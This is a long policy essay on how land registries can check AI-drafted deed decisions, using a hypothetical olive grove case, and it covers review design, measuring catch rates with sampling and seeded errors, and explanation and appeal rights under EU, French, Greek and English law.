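Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would review this justification before the agency could start using the system. Green does not propose removing people and letting the software decide.

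One objection to the first step is that, if experts doing their own jobs show little automation bias, Green's pessimism may rest too heavily on people who had no reason to care about the task. This is a fair criticism of the older experiments, but the problem remains, since wrong suggestions still misled the Los Angeles caseworkers, who had relevant experience.

Another reply is that poor oversight requirements can be replaced with better ones. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes two ways to check whether an organisation complies. One is for an inspector to use a checklist, asking whether staff have had training, whether they know about automation bias and whether there is a stop button. The other is to observe the overseers at work to see whether they detect and correct bad outputs. A registry could pass the checklist inspection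 even if its officials never opened a file. Observation comes close to what Green himself demands, so proposing it partly concedes his point.

Green's critics have a point that unaided review is also far from perfect, as the audit of Californian judgments showed. If a draft helps a hurried official find more defects, refusing to use it until the review is flawless would leave more people with wrong entries. But a registry needs figures for review with and without the draft before it can claim an improvement.

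Green's second step still holds despite these replies. Registries should keep the official, whom the law usually requires anyway, but they should not present the signature as a safeguard until they know what share of wrong drafts their officials catch. Someone other than the software's owner should also examine the evidence. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) recommends recording who justifies the assessment of a system, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action, and notes that the same public body may fill the justifying and scrutinising roles. A registry in that position could ask the national audit office to do the scrutinising.

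### Measures that would have caught the olive grove

Registries can strengthen review in several ways, most of which take up some of the time the software saves. The table compares six of them, using Anna's deed as the example.

| Measure | Would it catch the faulty power? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The official records a view before seeing the draft | Yes, if the official has to state which land the power covers | Much of the time saved, unless the questions are few |
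| Each finding links to a passage in the documents | Only if the software makes a finding about the land | Development work, and a risk that officials read nothing else |
| The official must read certain clauses | Very probably | About five minutes for each sale by an agent |
| A second official reads risky deeds | Probably, if that person opens the power independently | The second official's time |
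| A limit on each official's caseload | Not alone, but the head would have time to look | More staff or longer waits |
| Freedom to reject a draft without penalty | Not alone, but the head could act on a doubt | Some unnecessary refusals and delays |

*Trusting the Tool* summarises research which found that asking people to decide before they see a recommendation reduces over-reliance on it. But if the official has to review the whole file first, the draft saves almost no time. It would be quicker to ask the official a few factual questions before showing the draft. For a sale by an agent, the screen might ask which land the power of attorney covers and which land the deed transfers. An official who typed "olive grove by the river" and then "house plot by the road" would almost certainly notice that the power of attorney doesn't cover the land being sold.

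The questions need to be that specific. If the only question on the screen is whether the deed seems to be in order, the head may glance at it and answer yes. The police experiment suggests that the head will then take a matching draft as confirmation. Recording a view first can also make officials stubborn. Participants in the West Point comparison committed to an answer before they saw the advice, and they often dismissed correct advice. If the draft recommends refusal and the official wants to approve, the software should therefore open the passage the recommendation is based on before it accepts the signature. The official would not have to write a justification, so this step would be consistent with the Greek rule that officials need not explain a departure from the draft.

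Links to the documents help because they make checking easy. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but *Trusting the Tool* reports that they reduce it when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone. With a link, the official can look at the documents instead of relying on the software's explanation of why it considers the deed valid. The highlighting in the Greek drafts already makes some of this checking easier.

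The Californian assistant guards against invented quotations. It first retrieves the pages that seem relevant and has the language model pick out quotes and tables. A conventional program then searches for each one in the original file and discards any that it can't find. The model writes its recommendation only after this check, using the remaining evidence. A registry should require a similar check from its supplier.

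Even an accurate quotation can mislead the official. In Anna's file, a link from "power of attorney attached" would be as misleading as the tick. The software has to check whether the power covers the parcel and show the two descriptions of the land side by side. Even then, it may miss a relevant page. The Californian assistant, for example, retrieves either four or ten pages for each requirement. Suppose the first page of a power allows the agent to sell "all my land" and the third excludes the family home. If the software retrieves only the first page, the official will see an accurate quotation that supports the wrong answer.

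The registry can require officials to read certain clauses in full. Its lawyers should list these clauses for each type of deed, because a list written by the model would have the same gaps as the draft. For a sale by an agent, the list would include the whole power of attorney and the description of the land in the deed. At 72 seconds a page, a four-page power of attorney takes about five minutes to read. If one deed in ten involves a power of attorney, that adds about half a minute to the average review. A question about the page's content is a better check than a timer or a tick box, which would prove only that the page was open.

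A second reader is worth the added staff time for deeds that are both risky and hard to reverse. If 5% of deeds go to a second official for 20 minutes each, this adds an average of one minute per deed across the whole office. The second official should reach their own view before seeing the draft or the first official's decision. Otherwise, two officials may sign a deed that only one of them, or neither, has independently assessed.

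The registry also has to decide which deeds reach the second reader. *Beyond accuracy* notes that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, although its own experiment used a single model and did not test how well reviewers performed. A fixed rule that sends on every sale by an agent would include Anna's deed. If the registry sent on only drafts for which the software reports low confidence, her deed might never get a second reading, because the software found every document it searched for in her file and might report high confidence. The registry could send on low-confidence drafts as well, as long as it keeps the fixed categories.

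If a registry can adopt only one measure for powers of attorney, it should require the official to read the document and answer a question about the land. This directs the official to the document that contains the defect, and it works even if the software has misinterpreted that document completely.

### Caseloads and incentives

These measures will fail if officials do not have time for them. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) is mainly about user interfaces, but it also calls work design a critical and overlooked part of oversight. Research cited in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) found that people who receive automated advice are especially likely to skip independent checks when they have a lot on their minds, as an official with forty deeds to finish before going home would.

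An unsigned commentary on the news site Zougla quotes a tender document in which Greece's Cadastre estimates that each office or branch receives an average of 150 to 200 new requests a day. According to the document, staff shortages and the volume of new requests prevent offices from dealing with old cases on time. Many of the requests are probably simple ones, such as applications for certificates, so the estimate does not measure how many deeds each official reviews.

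The time allowed for each review affects how many officials an office needs. In a hypothetical office that receives 60 deeds a day, each official has six hours for review. At ten minutes per deed, an official can review 36 a day, so the office needs two officials. At 20 minutes, an official can review only 18, so it needs four. A manager with two officials may be tempted to allow ten minutes for every review, whatever is in the file. It would be more honest to let the backlog grow and show the ministry why.

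The registry should limit officials' workloads by review time rather than by number of deeds, because officials would reach a numerical limit fastest by picking the shortest deeds. Each type of deed should have its own time allowance, perhaps five minutes for a routine mortgage release and 25 for a sale by an agent, with more for very long contracts. The registry should measure these times in a trial with the mandatory questions switched on. The software can then assign a day's work that fits the hours available, and officials should be able to pass an unexpectedly difficult deed to a colleague or carry it over to the next day.

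Even without targets, officials have reasons to approve a draft, since a refusal means writing an explanation and perhaps answering a complaint. Paying them for each completed deed would give them another reason to approve. Paying them for changes to drafts would be no better, because they would start to alter correct drafts. A flat salary is safer, and any performance assessment should count a request for more information as finished work.

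Managers also have to let officials disagree with the software. Even if officials are legally free to reject a draft, a manager can discourage them from doing so by publishing a ranking of the fastest reviewers or by questioning only those who change the most drafts. Someone who changes many drafts may be reviewing the hardest cases, so the manager should look at the files before drawing any conclusion. The manager should look just as closely at the work of an official who has not changed a draft for months.

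A nervous official who is free to reject drafts may refuse sound deeds to stay out of trouble, which delays applicants. Registries can reduce this problem by making it as easy to ask for information as to approve or refuse. In Anna's case, the head should not have to choose between trusting Petros and accusing him of fraud. The head could instead click once to request Anna's approval of the sale. The registry should send the request directly to Anna rather than through Petros, who could forge her reply if he were dishonest. Anna would then learn about the sale before Maria became the owner.

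## Measuring whether the review catches errors

Even a registry with a carefully designed review needs to test whether its officials catch wrong drafts. It can re-examine a random sample of finished decisions and place deliberately wrong drafts among the real ones. The results are simple to calculate, but both methods take staff time, and small tests leave a lot of uncertainty.

### Draft errors and the catch rate

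The registry has to decide what counts as a wrong draft. Two Greek public bodies have described the Hellenic Cadastre's AI tool differently. In a letter of May 2026, the Cadastre wrote that the tool identifies the applicable legal rule and possible legal defects. Later that year, in *Απάντηση στην υπ’ αρ. 5777-561/2.6.2026 Ερώτηση και Αίτηση Κατάθεσης Εγγράφων*, the Greek Ministry of Digital Governance called it a "digital assistant" that helps the reviewer find the documents attached to a deed and compare them with those the law requires.

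By the ministry's description, the draft approval in Anna's case contains no mistake, because every required document was there. A registry that counted errors this way could report excellent results even if Maria became the owner of Anna's plot. The registry should count a draft as wrong if it proposes an outcome that the law does not allow in that case, regardless of what the registry designed the software to check.

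The draft error rate, *e*, is the share of drafts that are wrong. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of those wrong drafts that the deciding official corrects before they take effect. Officials miss the rest, so the share of all drafts that end as wrong decisions is *e* × (1 − *c*).

Suppose a registry produces 10,000 drafts a year with *e* = 2%, so 200 drafts are wrong. If *c* = 60%, officials correct 120 of them and 80 remain wrong. If *c* = 90%, only 20 remain wrong.

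Better software lowers the error rate, *e*, but it may also lower the catch rate, *c*, because officials who rarely see a wrong draft may stop looking for errors. If a new model halved the hypothetical error rate to 1% while the catch rate fell from 90% to 60%, the registry would have 40 wrong decisions instead of 20. A supplier that tested only the software would report an improvement and miss the increase in wrong decisions.

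Academic tests of language models, too, can help a registry judge how often a model gets the law wrong, but not how often its own officials would notice. Demetriou's *Assessing ChatGPT's legal reasoning in statutory land consolidation*, for example, examines how ChatGPT handles the Cypriot law on regrouping scattered farm plots.

### Why the override rate proves little

The override rate is the share of drafts that officials change. Managers will be tempted to rely on it because the software can record it easily. If officials never change a correct draft, the override rate equals *e* × *c*. In the hypothetical registry with a catch rate of 60%, that is 2% × 60%, or 1.2%.

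A second hypothetical registry has *e* = 1.3% and *c* of about 92%, which also gives an override rate of 1.2%. Its software produces 130 wrong drafts in 10,000, its officials correct 120, and about 10 become wrong decisions. The two registries would publish the same override rate, although the first makes eight times as many wrong decisions.

In practice, officials also change some correct drafts, since people sometimes reject good advice. Suppose officials in the first registry wrongly change 0.5% of its 9,800 correct drafts. This adds 49 overrides and 49 wrong decisions. The override rate rises from 1.2% to about 1.7%, and the number of wrong decisions rises from 80 to 129. A manager could mistake the extra overrides for more careful review.

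The override rate is still useful as an alarm. If it falls suddenly after a change of staff, or stays at zero over thousands of difficult deeds, someone should look at the files.

### Re-examining a random sample

Blind re-examination measures the errors that remain after review. The registry picks finished decisions at random, and an experienced official who had no part in them decides each case again from the documents, without seeing the AI draft or the earlier decision. If the two outcomes differ, a third person decides which was right and notes whether the law allowed both.

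A small sample can reveal a serious problem without measuring it precisely. In the audit of Californian default judgments, the court should have refused judgment in four of the 100 cases. If those cases were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 10%.

Suppose the second official finds no errors in a sample of 300 decisions. The registry can then be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 1%, which still allows about 100 wrong decisions in 10,000. This is because, if 1% of all decisions were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. A registry with 80 wrong decisions in 10,000 would find no errors in such a sample about 9% of the time, and one with 20 would find none about 55% of the time.

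To lower that upper limit to 0.2%, the registry would need about 1,500 cases without an error. At a hypothetical 20 minutes per case, checking 300 cases takes 100 hours and checking 1,500 takes 500. By comparison, officials need almost 1,700 hours to review 10,000 drafts at ten minutes each. Most registries have time for a sample of 300, and they can combine results from several years as long as the software and the review process stay the same.

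Re-examining the file cannot reveal errors that the documents do not show, such as accepting a skilful forgery or overlooking an heir whom nobody mentioned. For part of the sample, the registry should look beyond the file, for example by contacting the former owner at an address that did not come from the application.

A random sample is also a slow way to measure the catch rate. With *e* = 2%, 300 cases contain only about six wrong drafts. The registry would have to re-examine about 2,500 cases to find 50 wrong drafts.

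### Placing seeded errors among real drafts

Seeding drafts with errors solves this problem, because the registry then knows in advance which drafts are wrong. Airport security uses a similar method, in which software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener reports them.

Suppose a registry seeds 50 errors and its officials catch 40. The catch rate in the test is 80%, but the 95% interval (using Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions) runs from about 67% to 89%. For 10,000 drafts with *e* = 2%, 66 errors would survive review at the lower rate and 22 at the upper rate. If the registry seeded 200 errors and officials caught the same 80%, the interval would narrow to between 74% and 85%.

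The result depends heavily on which errors the registry plants in the test drafts. If every planted error is a missing signature that the draft overlooks, the test measures only whether officials notice missing signatures. The registry should copy the kinds of mistake it has found in re-examined cases, complaints and appeals. One test file could contain a power of attorney for a different plot, and another could contain a draft that cites a clause the deed does not contain. Some of the test drafts should wrongly refuse valid deeds.

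The registry also has to decide what counts as catching an error. If a draft decision overlooks missing proof that the seller may sell the plot, an official who asks for that proof has caught the error. Sending the file back because a page is hard to read doesn't count, even though it delays the entry.

Officials should know that the registry seeds errors, but not when or where. If they expect a test in the first week of March, they will read more carefully that week. Seeding a few errors each week throughout the year gives a more realistic measure of how many errors they catch. After each test, the registry can show the official the error. It should then retire that file, because colleagues will talk about it.

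The registry can compare the seeded catch rate with its other figures. If officials never change a correct draft, the catch rate equals the override rate divided by the sum of the override rate and the share of wrong decisions in the random sample. For example, if officials override 1.2% of drafts and 0.8% of sampled decisions are wrong, the catch rate is 1.2 divided by 2.0, or 60%. If the seeded catch rate is 90%, the seeded errors were probably easier to spot than real ones. Both estimates are rough, so only a large gap is worth investigating.

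These tests are poor evidence about individual officials. If ten officials share 50 seeded errors equally, each gets five. An official who catches 80% of errors in the long run still has about a one in four chance of missing two or more. The registry should use the results to improve training, workloads and screens, not to decide pay or discipline.

### Keeping a seeded error out of the register

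If an error planted to test reviewers reaches the register, it would harm someone uninvolved in the test. Even before anything is registered, a test application for a real parcel takes a place in the queue and may delay a real sale. It is therefore safer to use invented people and parcels, or altered copies of closed files, than to attach a wrong draft to a deed someone is waiting for.

Several safeguards should work independently of each other:

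- The program that makes entries rejects every reference number on a list of seeded files, even if an official has signed. The registry tests this block before it sends out the first file.
- The invented parcels exist only in a copy of the register that officials can search but the public cannot.
- The software holds back all notices, certificates, fees and requests for information in seeded cases, so that no real notary or owner receives one.
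- A named person outside the office keeps the list and checks every day that each seeded file has been either withdrawn or is still waiting for review.

If a seeded error gets past the block, the registry should stop all seeding until it has found the cause. Its internal rules should also state that a signature on a seeded file has no legal effect.

### Separate rates for each kind of deed and mistake

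The most harmful cases can be lost in an average, so the table divides the 10,000 hypothetical drafts with *e* = 2% and *c* = 60% first by type of deed and then, separately, by the outcome that the software proposed.

| Hypothetical group | Wrong drafts | Caught | Catch rate | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 drafts | 200 | 120 | 60% | 80 |
| 8,000 sales by owners | 80 | 72 | 90% | 8 |
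| 2,000 sales by agents | 120 | 48 | 40% | 72 |
| All drafted approvals | 150 | 75 | 50% | 75 |
| All drafted refusals | 50 | 45 | 90% | 5 |

Sales by agents make up a fifth of the drafts but nine-tenths of the surviving errors. A simple random sample of 300 drafts would include only about 60 of these sales. The registry should therefore draw a separate sample for each type of deed (stratified sampling). If it samples 150 from each group, it has to weight the results by the total number of deeds in each group before it calculates a rate for the whole office.

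The last two rows show why wrong approvals and wrong refusals need separate catch rates. Officials may well examine a drafted refusal more closely because they expect the applicant to object. A registry that tested only drafted refusals would find a catch rate of 90% and overlook nearly all of the errors its reviewers fail to catch.

Small registries will not have enough cases for precise estimates for every type of deed. They should focus most of their effort on types that are risky and hard to reverse, and accept wide intervals for the rest.

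### Why complaints come late and undercount errors

Complaints are free to collect, but they are a poor substitute for testing. In the hypothetical registry above, 75 of the 80 surviving errors are approvals that satisfied the applicant. If four of the five wrongly refused applicants complain within a year, but only three of the 75 owners harmed by an approval find out and complain in that time, the registry would count seven errors, most of them refusals.

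Greek law allows long delays of this kind. According to the Cadastre's letter, owners have eight years to challenge a mistake in court if it is in the first entries, which record who owned each parcel when the cadastre began operating in an area. Approvals of later deeds follow other rules, but the Greek tool came into use only in September 2024, so a low number of complaints about its drafts would prove little.

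A growing caseload makes complaints even more misleading. If a registry doubles its output and most errors take three years to surface, most of this year's complaints concern decisions made when output was half as large. Dividing them by this year's output makes the complaint rate look about half its true level.

Registries may also dismiss complaints without finding out whether the owner was right. The PASOK members' question cites 13,713 requests for correction from the Greek cadastral survey that were inadmissible and never reached a committee. Some of those requests may have been unfounded, but the figure doesn't show how many. A registry should record such requests as unresolved rather than as proof that the entry was correct.

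### Acting on the results

A registry should set its limits before it sees any results, because a manager with a backlog is likely to find a reason to carry on. Someone outside the unit that runs the software should have the power to enforce those limits.

The Hellenic Cadastre already has experience with a similar rule. In its letter, the Cadastre mentions sample checks of deliverables under ISO 2859-2:1985, an international standard under which an inspector accepts a batch only if a sample from it contains no more than a set number of defects. The letter does not mention such checks for AI drafts, but the Cadastre could adapt the method.

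For example, a registry could re-examine 300 decisions on one type of deed and suspend AI drafting for that type if it finds three or more errors. This rule would trigger a suspension about 94% of the time if the true rate of wrong decisions were 2%, and about 2% of the time if it were 0.2%. A registry that wants to react to smaller problems can choose a lower limit, but it will then suspend drafting more often without good reason.

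Some mistakes justify suspending AI drafting even without statistics. If a draft contains an invented clause and an official signs it, the registry should stop AI drafting for that type of deed until it knows how this happened. Officials can still decide these deeds without a draft, but applicants will wait longer, so the rules should also set out which tests the software has to pass before drafting resumes.

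The registry should run a new test whenever the model, its instructions or the law it applies changes, even if the supplier describes a new model as an improvement. It can run the old and new versions on the same set of past deeds with known outcomes and compare the mistakes. The new version may make fewer mistakes overall but still fail on powers of attorney that the old one handled correctly. The registry should then repeat the seeded test, because officials who have learned the old model's weaknesses may not notice the new one's.

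If a test reveals a pattern, the registry also has to look for it in past decisions. In Anna's case, it would search for other sales by agents where the power of attorney describes the land only in words. It should start with parcels that the new owner has not yet resold or mortgaged. The law on rectification determines what it can do about a registered title.

The hypothetical figures in the table show why a targeted search makes sense. Rereading all 2,000 sales by agents, at 20 minutes each, would take about 670 hours, or roughly nine hours per error if the readers found every error. Rereading the 8,000 sales by owners would take about 330 hours per error.

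Regular testing also needs computing capacity reserved for it, even when the office is busy. In its reply to the PASOK members, the ministry said the Cadastre had switched off a project-monitoring system because it took resources from other services. That system did not check deeds, but a registry could easily drop its accuracy tests for the same reason.

### What registries and public auditors publish

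Published figures about the Greek tool mostly cover speed, cost and volume. Microsoft's *From months to days* (2024) puts the cost of an assessment at 0.11 euros, less than the 0.30 euros Greek officials had suggested. Microsoft also claims that the system improved owners' legal security, and the OECD database entry lists fewer errors as an expected benefit, but neither claim comes with an error rate. Whoever ran the speed tests that tameteora.gr reported at the launch could also have counted wrong drafts.

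When PASOK members asked about accuracy checks, the ministry wrote that the software never replaces the reviewer. The ministry did not describe any periodic check or give a figure.

Solicitors Journal's *HM Land Registry achieves remarkable progress* says the registry for England and Wales reduced its outstanding applications in 2025–26 "without compromising on accuracy or integrity", but gives no error rate to support this. The registry prevented more than £63 million worth of fraudulent applications, according to the article, but nobody can calculate a catch rate from that figure because it excludes the fraud that staff missed. The registry also sent over 100,000 fewer requisition letters. This is probably because applications improved after it gave conveyancers training and data about their own avoidable mistakes, but less thorough checking would reduce the number too.

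The Greek Court of Audit's report 5/2025 comments on the AI tool but is mainly about the national survey that created the cadastre. Kathimerini's account of the report covers 199 survey contracts, about 1 billion euros in costs and roughly 233,000 pending objections and requests for correction, but not AI. RE+D Magazine's *Hellenic Cadastre nears completion after decades of implementation* (2026), a largely identical article from Protothema and the PASOK members all mention the court's remarks on AI, but none describes auditors comparing drafts with the correct outcomes. When Ta Nea returned to the court's findings in November 2026, it led with surveys that had closed before anyone examined all the objections.

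In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit went further with other government software, publishing an audit of nine algorithms that Dutch public bodies used. The auditors assessed each one against the same requirements for governance, data and models, privacy and IT controls, and also considered ethical risks. Three algorithms met all the basic requirements. The other six had problems that included weak control over performance, possible bias and the risk of unauthorised access.

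An auditor could use the same approach to find out whether a registry tests its software, controls changes to the model and restricts access to the data. But a registry could have all these controls and its officials could still miss half of the wrong approvals, so the auditor should also draw a random sample of signed decisions and have independent lawyers decide them again, starting with sales by agents.

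## Giving reasons, keeping records and hearing appeals

Even a well-tested review will miss some wrong decisions, and the people those decisions harm need a way to challenge them. An applicant can do so only if the registry explains its decision and keeps a record of how it decided. An owner in Anna's position first has to learn that someone has applied to change her entry.

### What a refusal should tell the applicant

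Suppose Petros had sold Maria the olive grove, which the power of attorney does cover. The deed identifies the grove by its parcel code, while the power of attorney describes it as "my olive grove by the river". The software does not match the two descriptions, so it wrongly drafts a refusal of Maria's valid deed. The head of the office signs the refusal.

A notice that gives the reason as "insufficient power of attorney" would be almost useless to her. She could not tell whether the registry thinks the power is forged, has expired or covers other land. A useful notice would tell her:

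- the legal requirement, which is that an agent needs the owner's authority to sell this parcel,
- the facts, which are that the power covers an olive grove by the river and the registry could not establish that the parcel is that grove,
- what evidence would settle the matter, such as a surveyor's statement,
- that software proposed the refusal and a named official decided on it,
- where she can challenge the decision, and by what date.

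Greek officials have a ready-made structure for the legal part, because the law limits them to six checks. In the bill for Law 5076/2023, the Greek Ministry of Digital Governance restated them. The office checks whether:

1. it is responsible for the area,
2. the law requires registration of this kind of right and deed,
3. the deed meets the legal conditions for taking effect,
4. the supporting documents are complete and accurate,
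5. the register shows the person disposing of the right as its holder,
6. anyone who files on another person's behalf is entitled to do so.

Each refusal should name the check that failed, since a refusal that fits none of them is open to challenge.

This list could cause a dispute in Anna's original case, where Petros sells the plot by the road. Maria's lawyer could argue that the head is not allowed to compare the power of attorney with the plot. The sixth check concerns whoever files the application, and the third covers only formalities without which the law expressly forbids registration. The head could reply that a sale without authority does not bind the owner, so the deed cannot take effect. A registry should settle such questions in written instructions before software runs the check. Otherwise a judge may overturn refusals the registry thought were correct.

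Registries are most likely to leave out the sentence about software. Article 11 of Law 5142/2024 does not require the Cadastre to tell applicants about the AI recommendation. Even after an official has adopted a draft, knowing that it came from software helps Maria's lawyer decide what kind of mistake to look for. Software may miss a match because the words differ, even if an official from the area might recognise the grove from its description.

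Officials need to record reasons for approvals too, even though the applicant will not ask for them. One line is enough for a sale by an agent: "The power of attorney, page 2, covers this parcel." An official can't honestly write that line without opening the document, and if it were wrong, Anna would have a specific claim to challenge.

### The right to an explanation in EU law

The leading case on explaining automated decisions is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her, the company claimed that a trade secret prevented it from telling her more than it already had. The information it had given her suggested, despite the refusal, that her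 credit was very good.

Article 15 of the GDPR gives people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The CJEU read this as a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of a system does not excuse an organisation from giving this explanation. For a credit profile, the court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how far the result would have changed with different data.

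That suggestion suits land registration well. The registry could tell Maria that it would have accepted the deed if the power of attorney had contained the parcel code, so that she would know why the deed was refused and how to correct it.

The words "actually applied" are harder to satisfy with a language model. If an official asks the model why it drafted a refusal, it will produce a plausible explanation, but that explanation is new text and may not describe how the model arrived at the draft. A registry can give a more reliable explanation if the model only extracts facts and a conventional program applies the rules. The registry can then show Maria the extracted facts and the rule that led to the refusal.

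The ruling covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. *SCHUFA* extended that category to some scores that others rely on heavily, but the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* points out that it did not settle how much information people can demand. *Dun & Bradstreet* settled much of that question without widening the category. A registry whose officials examine every file therefore owes less explanation under Article 15 than one whose officials sign drafts unread, but Maria cannot tell which kind she is dealing with. The sensible policy is to give everyone the same explanation, which takes little extra work if the draft already records its findings.

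### Article 86 and the French disclosure rule

Article 86 of the AI Act can apply even when a person makes the final decision. It covers decisions that rely on the output of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III and that have legal or similarly significant effects. People who consider that such a decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights have a right to a clear explanation, from the organisation that made it, of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

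The Greek tool is probably not high-risk, so Maria could not rely on the Article 86 right to an explanation in Athens, though she might in Zagreb, where a court keeps the register. EU or national law can restrict the right, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide it. It gives her an explanation rather than a new decision. Article 86 was due to apply from August 2026, but it depends on the high-risk category, and the EU has postponed most of the rules for that category. A registry should check the amended text before it tells people they can use the right.

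France has a broader rule for public bodies, which applies whether or not a system is high-risk or uses AI. Under article L. 311-3-1 of the French code on relations between the public and the administration, an individual decision made on the basis of an algorithm must state this explicitly. The person can then ask the authority to explain, in intelligible form:

- how much the algorithm contributed to the decision, and in what way,
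- which data it processed and where they came from,
- the parameters it used and, where appropriate, their weight in the person's case,
- the operations it carried out.

Larger French authorities must also publish the rules of the main algorithms they use for individual decisions, with exceptions to protect, for example, national security and the investigation of offences.

The first item on the French list is the most useful for drafted decisions because it covers decisions that are only partly automated. The registry would have to tell Maria that software proposed the refusal and whether an official then compared two documents. The item about weights fits a points system for allocating housing better than a language model, whose billions of internal numbers mean nothing individually. A registry could meet the purpose of the rule by listing the documents the model received and the questions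 it had to answer.

In 2018 France's Constitutional Council ruled that a public authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval. To rely on an algorithm alone, the authority must also be able to explain in detail how it worked in the person's case. A registry that let a language model decide cases by itself would struggle to give that explanation.

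### What the case file must hold

The registry has to keep the draft the software produced, because a judge may examine the decision years after an official signed it. The registry cannot count on recreating the draft by running the deed through the software again. The supplier may have withdrawn that version of the model, and even the same version can give different answers to the same question.

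| Record | What a court can establish from it |
|---|---|
| The deed and attachments as filed, and the register entry at that time | What the official could have known |
| The model version, its instructions and the rules applied | Which checks the software was set up to make |
| The facts and passages the software extracted | Whether it found the clause that mattered |
| The draft and any warnings | What the official saw before deciding |
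| The official's changes and answers to mandatory questions | Whether the official formed a separate view |
| The times at which the official opened each document and signed | Whether the official had time to read it |
| The signed decision and the signatory's authority | Who decided, and whether that person had the power to |
| Notices, with addresses and delivery dates | Who could have objected, and when a deadline began |

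In the olive grove case, these records would show that the software extracted "olive grove by the river" correctly but found no matching parcel. They would also show whether the head opened the power of attorney. Without the records, the registry could defend itself only with the signed refusal and the official's memory of one deed among thousands.

The AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. That minimum is too short for land, because an owner may discover a wrong approval only when trying to sell. The registry should keep the file for as long as someone can still challenge the entry. It should also store the file so that nobody can alter it unnoticed, since the registry will often be the party defending the decision.

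### Privacy and suppliers' secrets

Keeping files for a long time puts the privacy of the people in them at risk. A power of attorney may come with a medical letter, and a deed may reveal family relationships, debts and tax numbers. The registry can reduce the risk by storing each document once and linking to it from the case file. The registry's contract should require the supplier to delete its copies after producing the draft.

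The records also contain information about officials. Managers could easily use a log of how long each official spent on each page to rank staff. Courts, auditors and anyone investigating a particular mistake need these times, but managers do not need routine access to them. The times can also mislead, because an official may have read a printed copy or discussed the deed with a colleague. The official should have a chance to explain before anyone draws a conclusion from them.

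Suppliers will sometimes object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. In *Dun & Bradstreet*, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that an organisation that considers information protected must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests and determines how much the person may see. The CJEU also held that EU law does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access if it would compromise a trade secret, because the authority or court has to weigh each case.

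The same procedure applies to other people's data. A court-appointed expert in Vienna had proposed that CK receive a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, so that she could check the company's account. Maria might similarly want to see how the registry treated other powers of attorney that describe land only in words. A judge could examine those files and tell her whether the registry had been consistent, without giving her the names.

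Little of what Maria needs is a supplier's secret. The legal rules are public, and the registry can write its contract so that it owns the instructions given to the model. The supplier can keep the model's internal workings secret, because they would not help her show that the parcel is the grove.

The registry has a better reason to keep some fraud checks secret. If it announced that a price below half the market value triggers a closer look, a fraudster would set the price at 55%. A judge should still be able to see such a check if it contributed to a refusal, and the applicant should learn the facts the official relied on.

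### Challenging a refused deed in Greece

Maria's appeal against the refusal of the olive grove sale would go through four steps in Greece.

1. If the only problem is a formal omission, the office gives her five days to correct it.
2. If the office still refuses, it notifies her of the decision.
3. She challenges the refusal before the cadastral judge for the area where she filed the deed.
4. If the judge finds the refusal wrong, the office makes the entry.

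People cannot appeal against a refusal they have not heard about. On Rhodes, Kos and Leros, the old land registration offices closed without properly notifying applicants of some refusals. According to vimatisko.gr, the Cadastre now has to inform those applicants under the general cadastre law.

Law 2664/1998 sets the deadline for challenging a refusal to register a deed. Parliament has amended the law many times, so Maria's lawyer should check the deadline in the consolidated text on the day the refusal arrives. The refusal notice should also state the deadline, since a person without a lawyer is unlikely to find it. Maria should not rely on the longer, better-known deadlines for correcting the map, which do not apply to deeds.

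Disputes about boundaries and areas in those corrections follow a separate route. Under Law 5142/2024, as printed in Εφημερίδα της Κυβερνήσεως, a neighbour whose rights a correction would affect has 30 days after notice to object with reasons. The electronic system then assigns the case at random to a certified engineer, who must have no conflict of interest and must not be professionally based in the area. The dissatisfied side has 30 days to appeal to a second body made up of an engineer and a legal official or lawyer, also chosen at random. After that body decides, anyone with a legal interest has two months to go to the cadastral judge.

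Anyone who appeals to the judge in a mapping case must have the appeal recorded on the register page of each affected property within 15 days of filing, or the appeal is inadmissible. This protects prospective buyers. In return, the correction does not become final until the judge has ruled, and the office may make no later entry for the property before then.

### Objecting and appealing in England and Wales

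In England and Wales, almost anyone can object to a pending application under section 73 of the Land Registration Act 2002. This would be Anna's route if she heard about Petros's sale in time:

1. She sends HM Land Registry a signed statement that gives her grounds. If the registry has written to her about the application, its notice sets a deadline, usually 15 business days. If it has not, she can object until it completes the application.
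2. Unless the registrar is satisfied that her objection is groundless, the registrar must tell Maria about it and cannot decide the application until it is resolved.
3. If Anna and Maria cannot agree, the registrar must refer the matter to the First-tier Tribunal, an independent body that hears evidence from both sides.
4. The tribunal can decide the dispute itself or direct one of them to start court proceedings. If it decides, it can tell the registrar to complete the application or to cancel it.
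5. Whoever loses can seek permission to appeal to the Upper Tribunal, normally within 28 days of receiving written reasons.

Section 77 discourages careless objections, because a person who objects without reasonable cause can be liable for any resulting loss. That could include a neighbour who objects to a sale out of spite, but not an owner who finds a stranger selling her land.

Using AI at the second step is risky. If software drafted an assessment that Anna's objection was groundless and a caseworker signed it, she would never reach the tribunal. A registry may use software to sort objections by subject, but an official should read each one before dismissing it.

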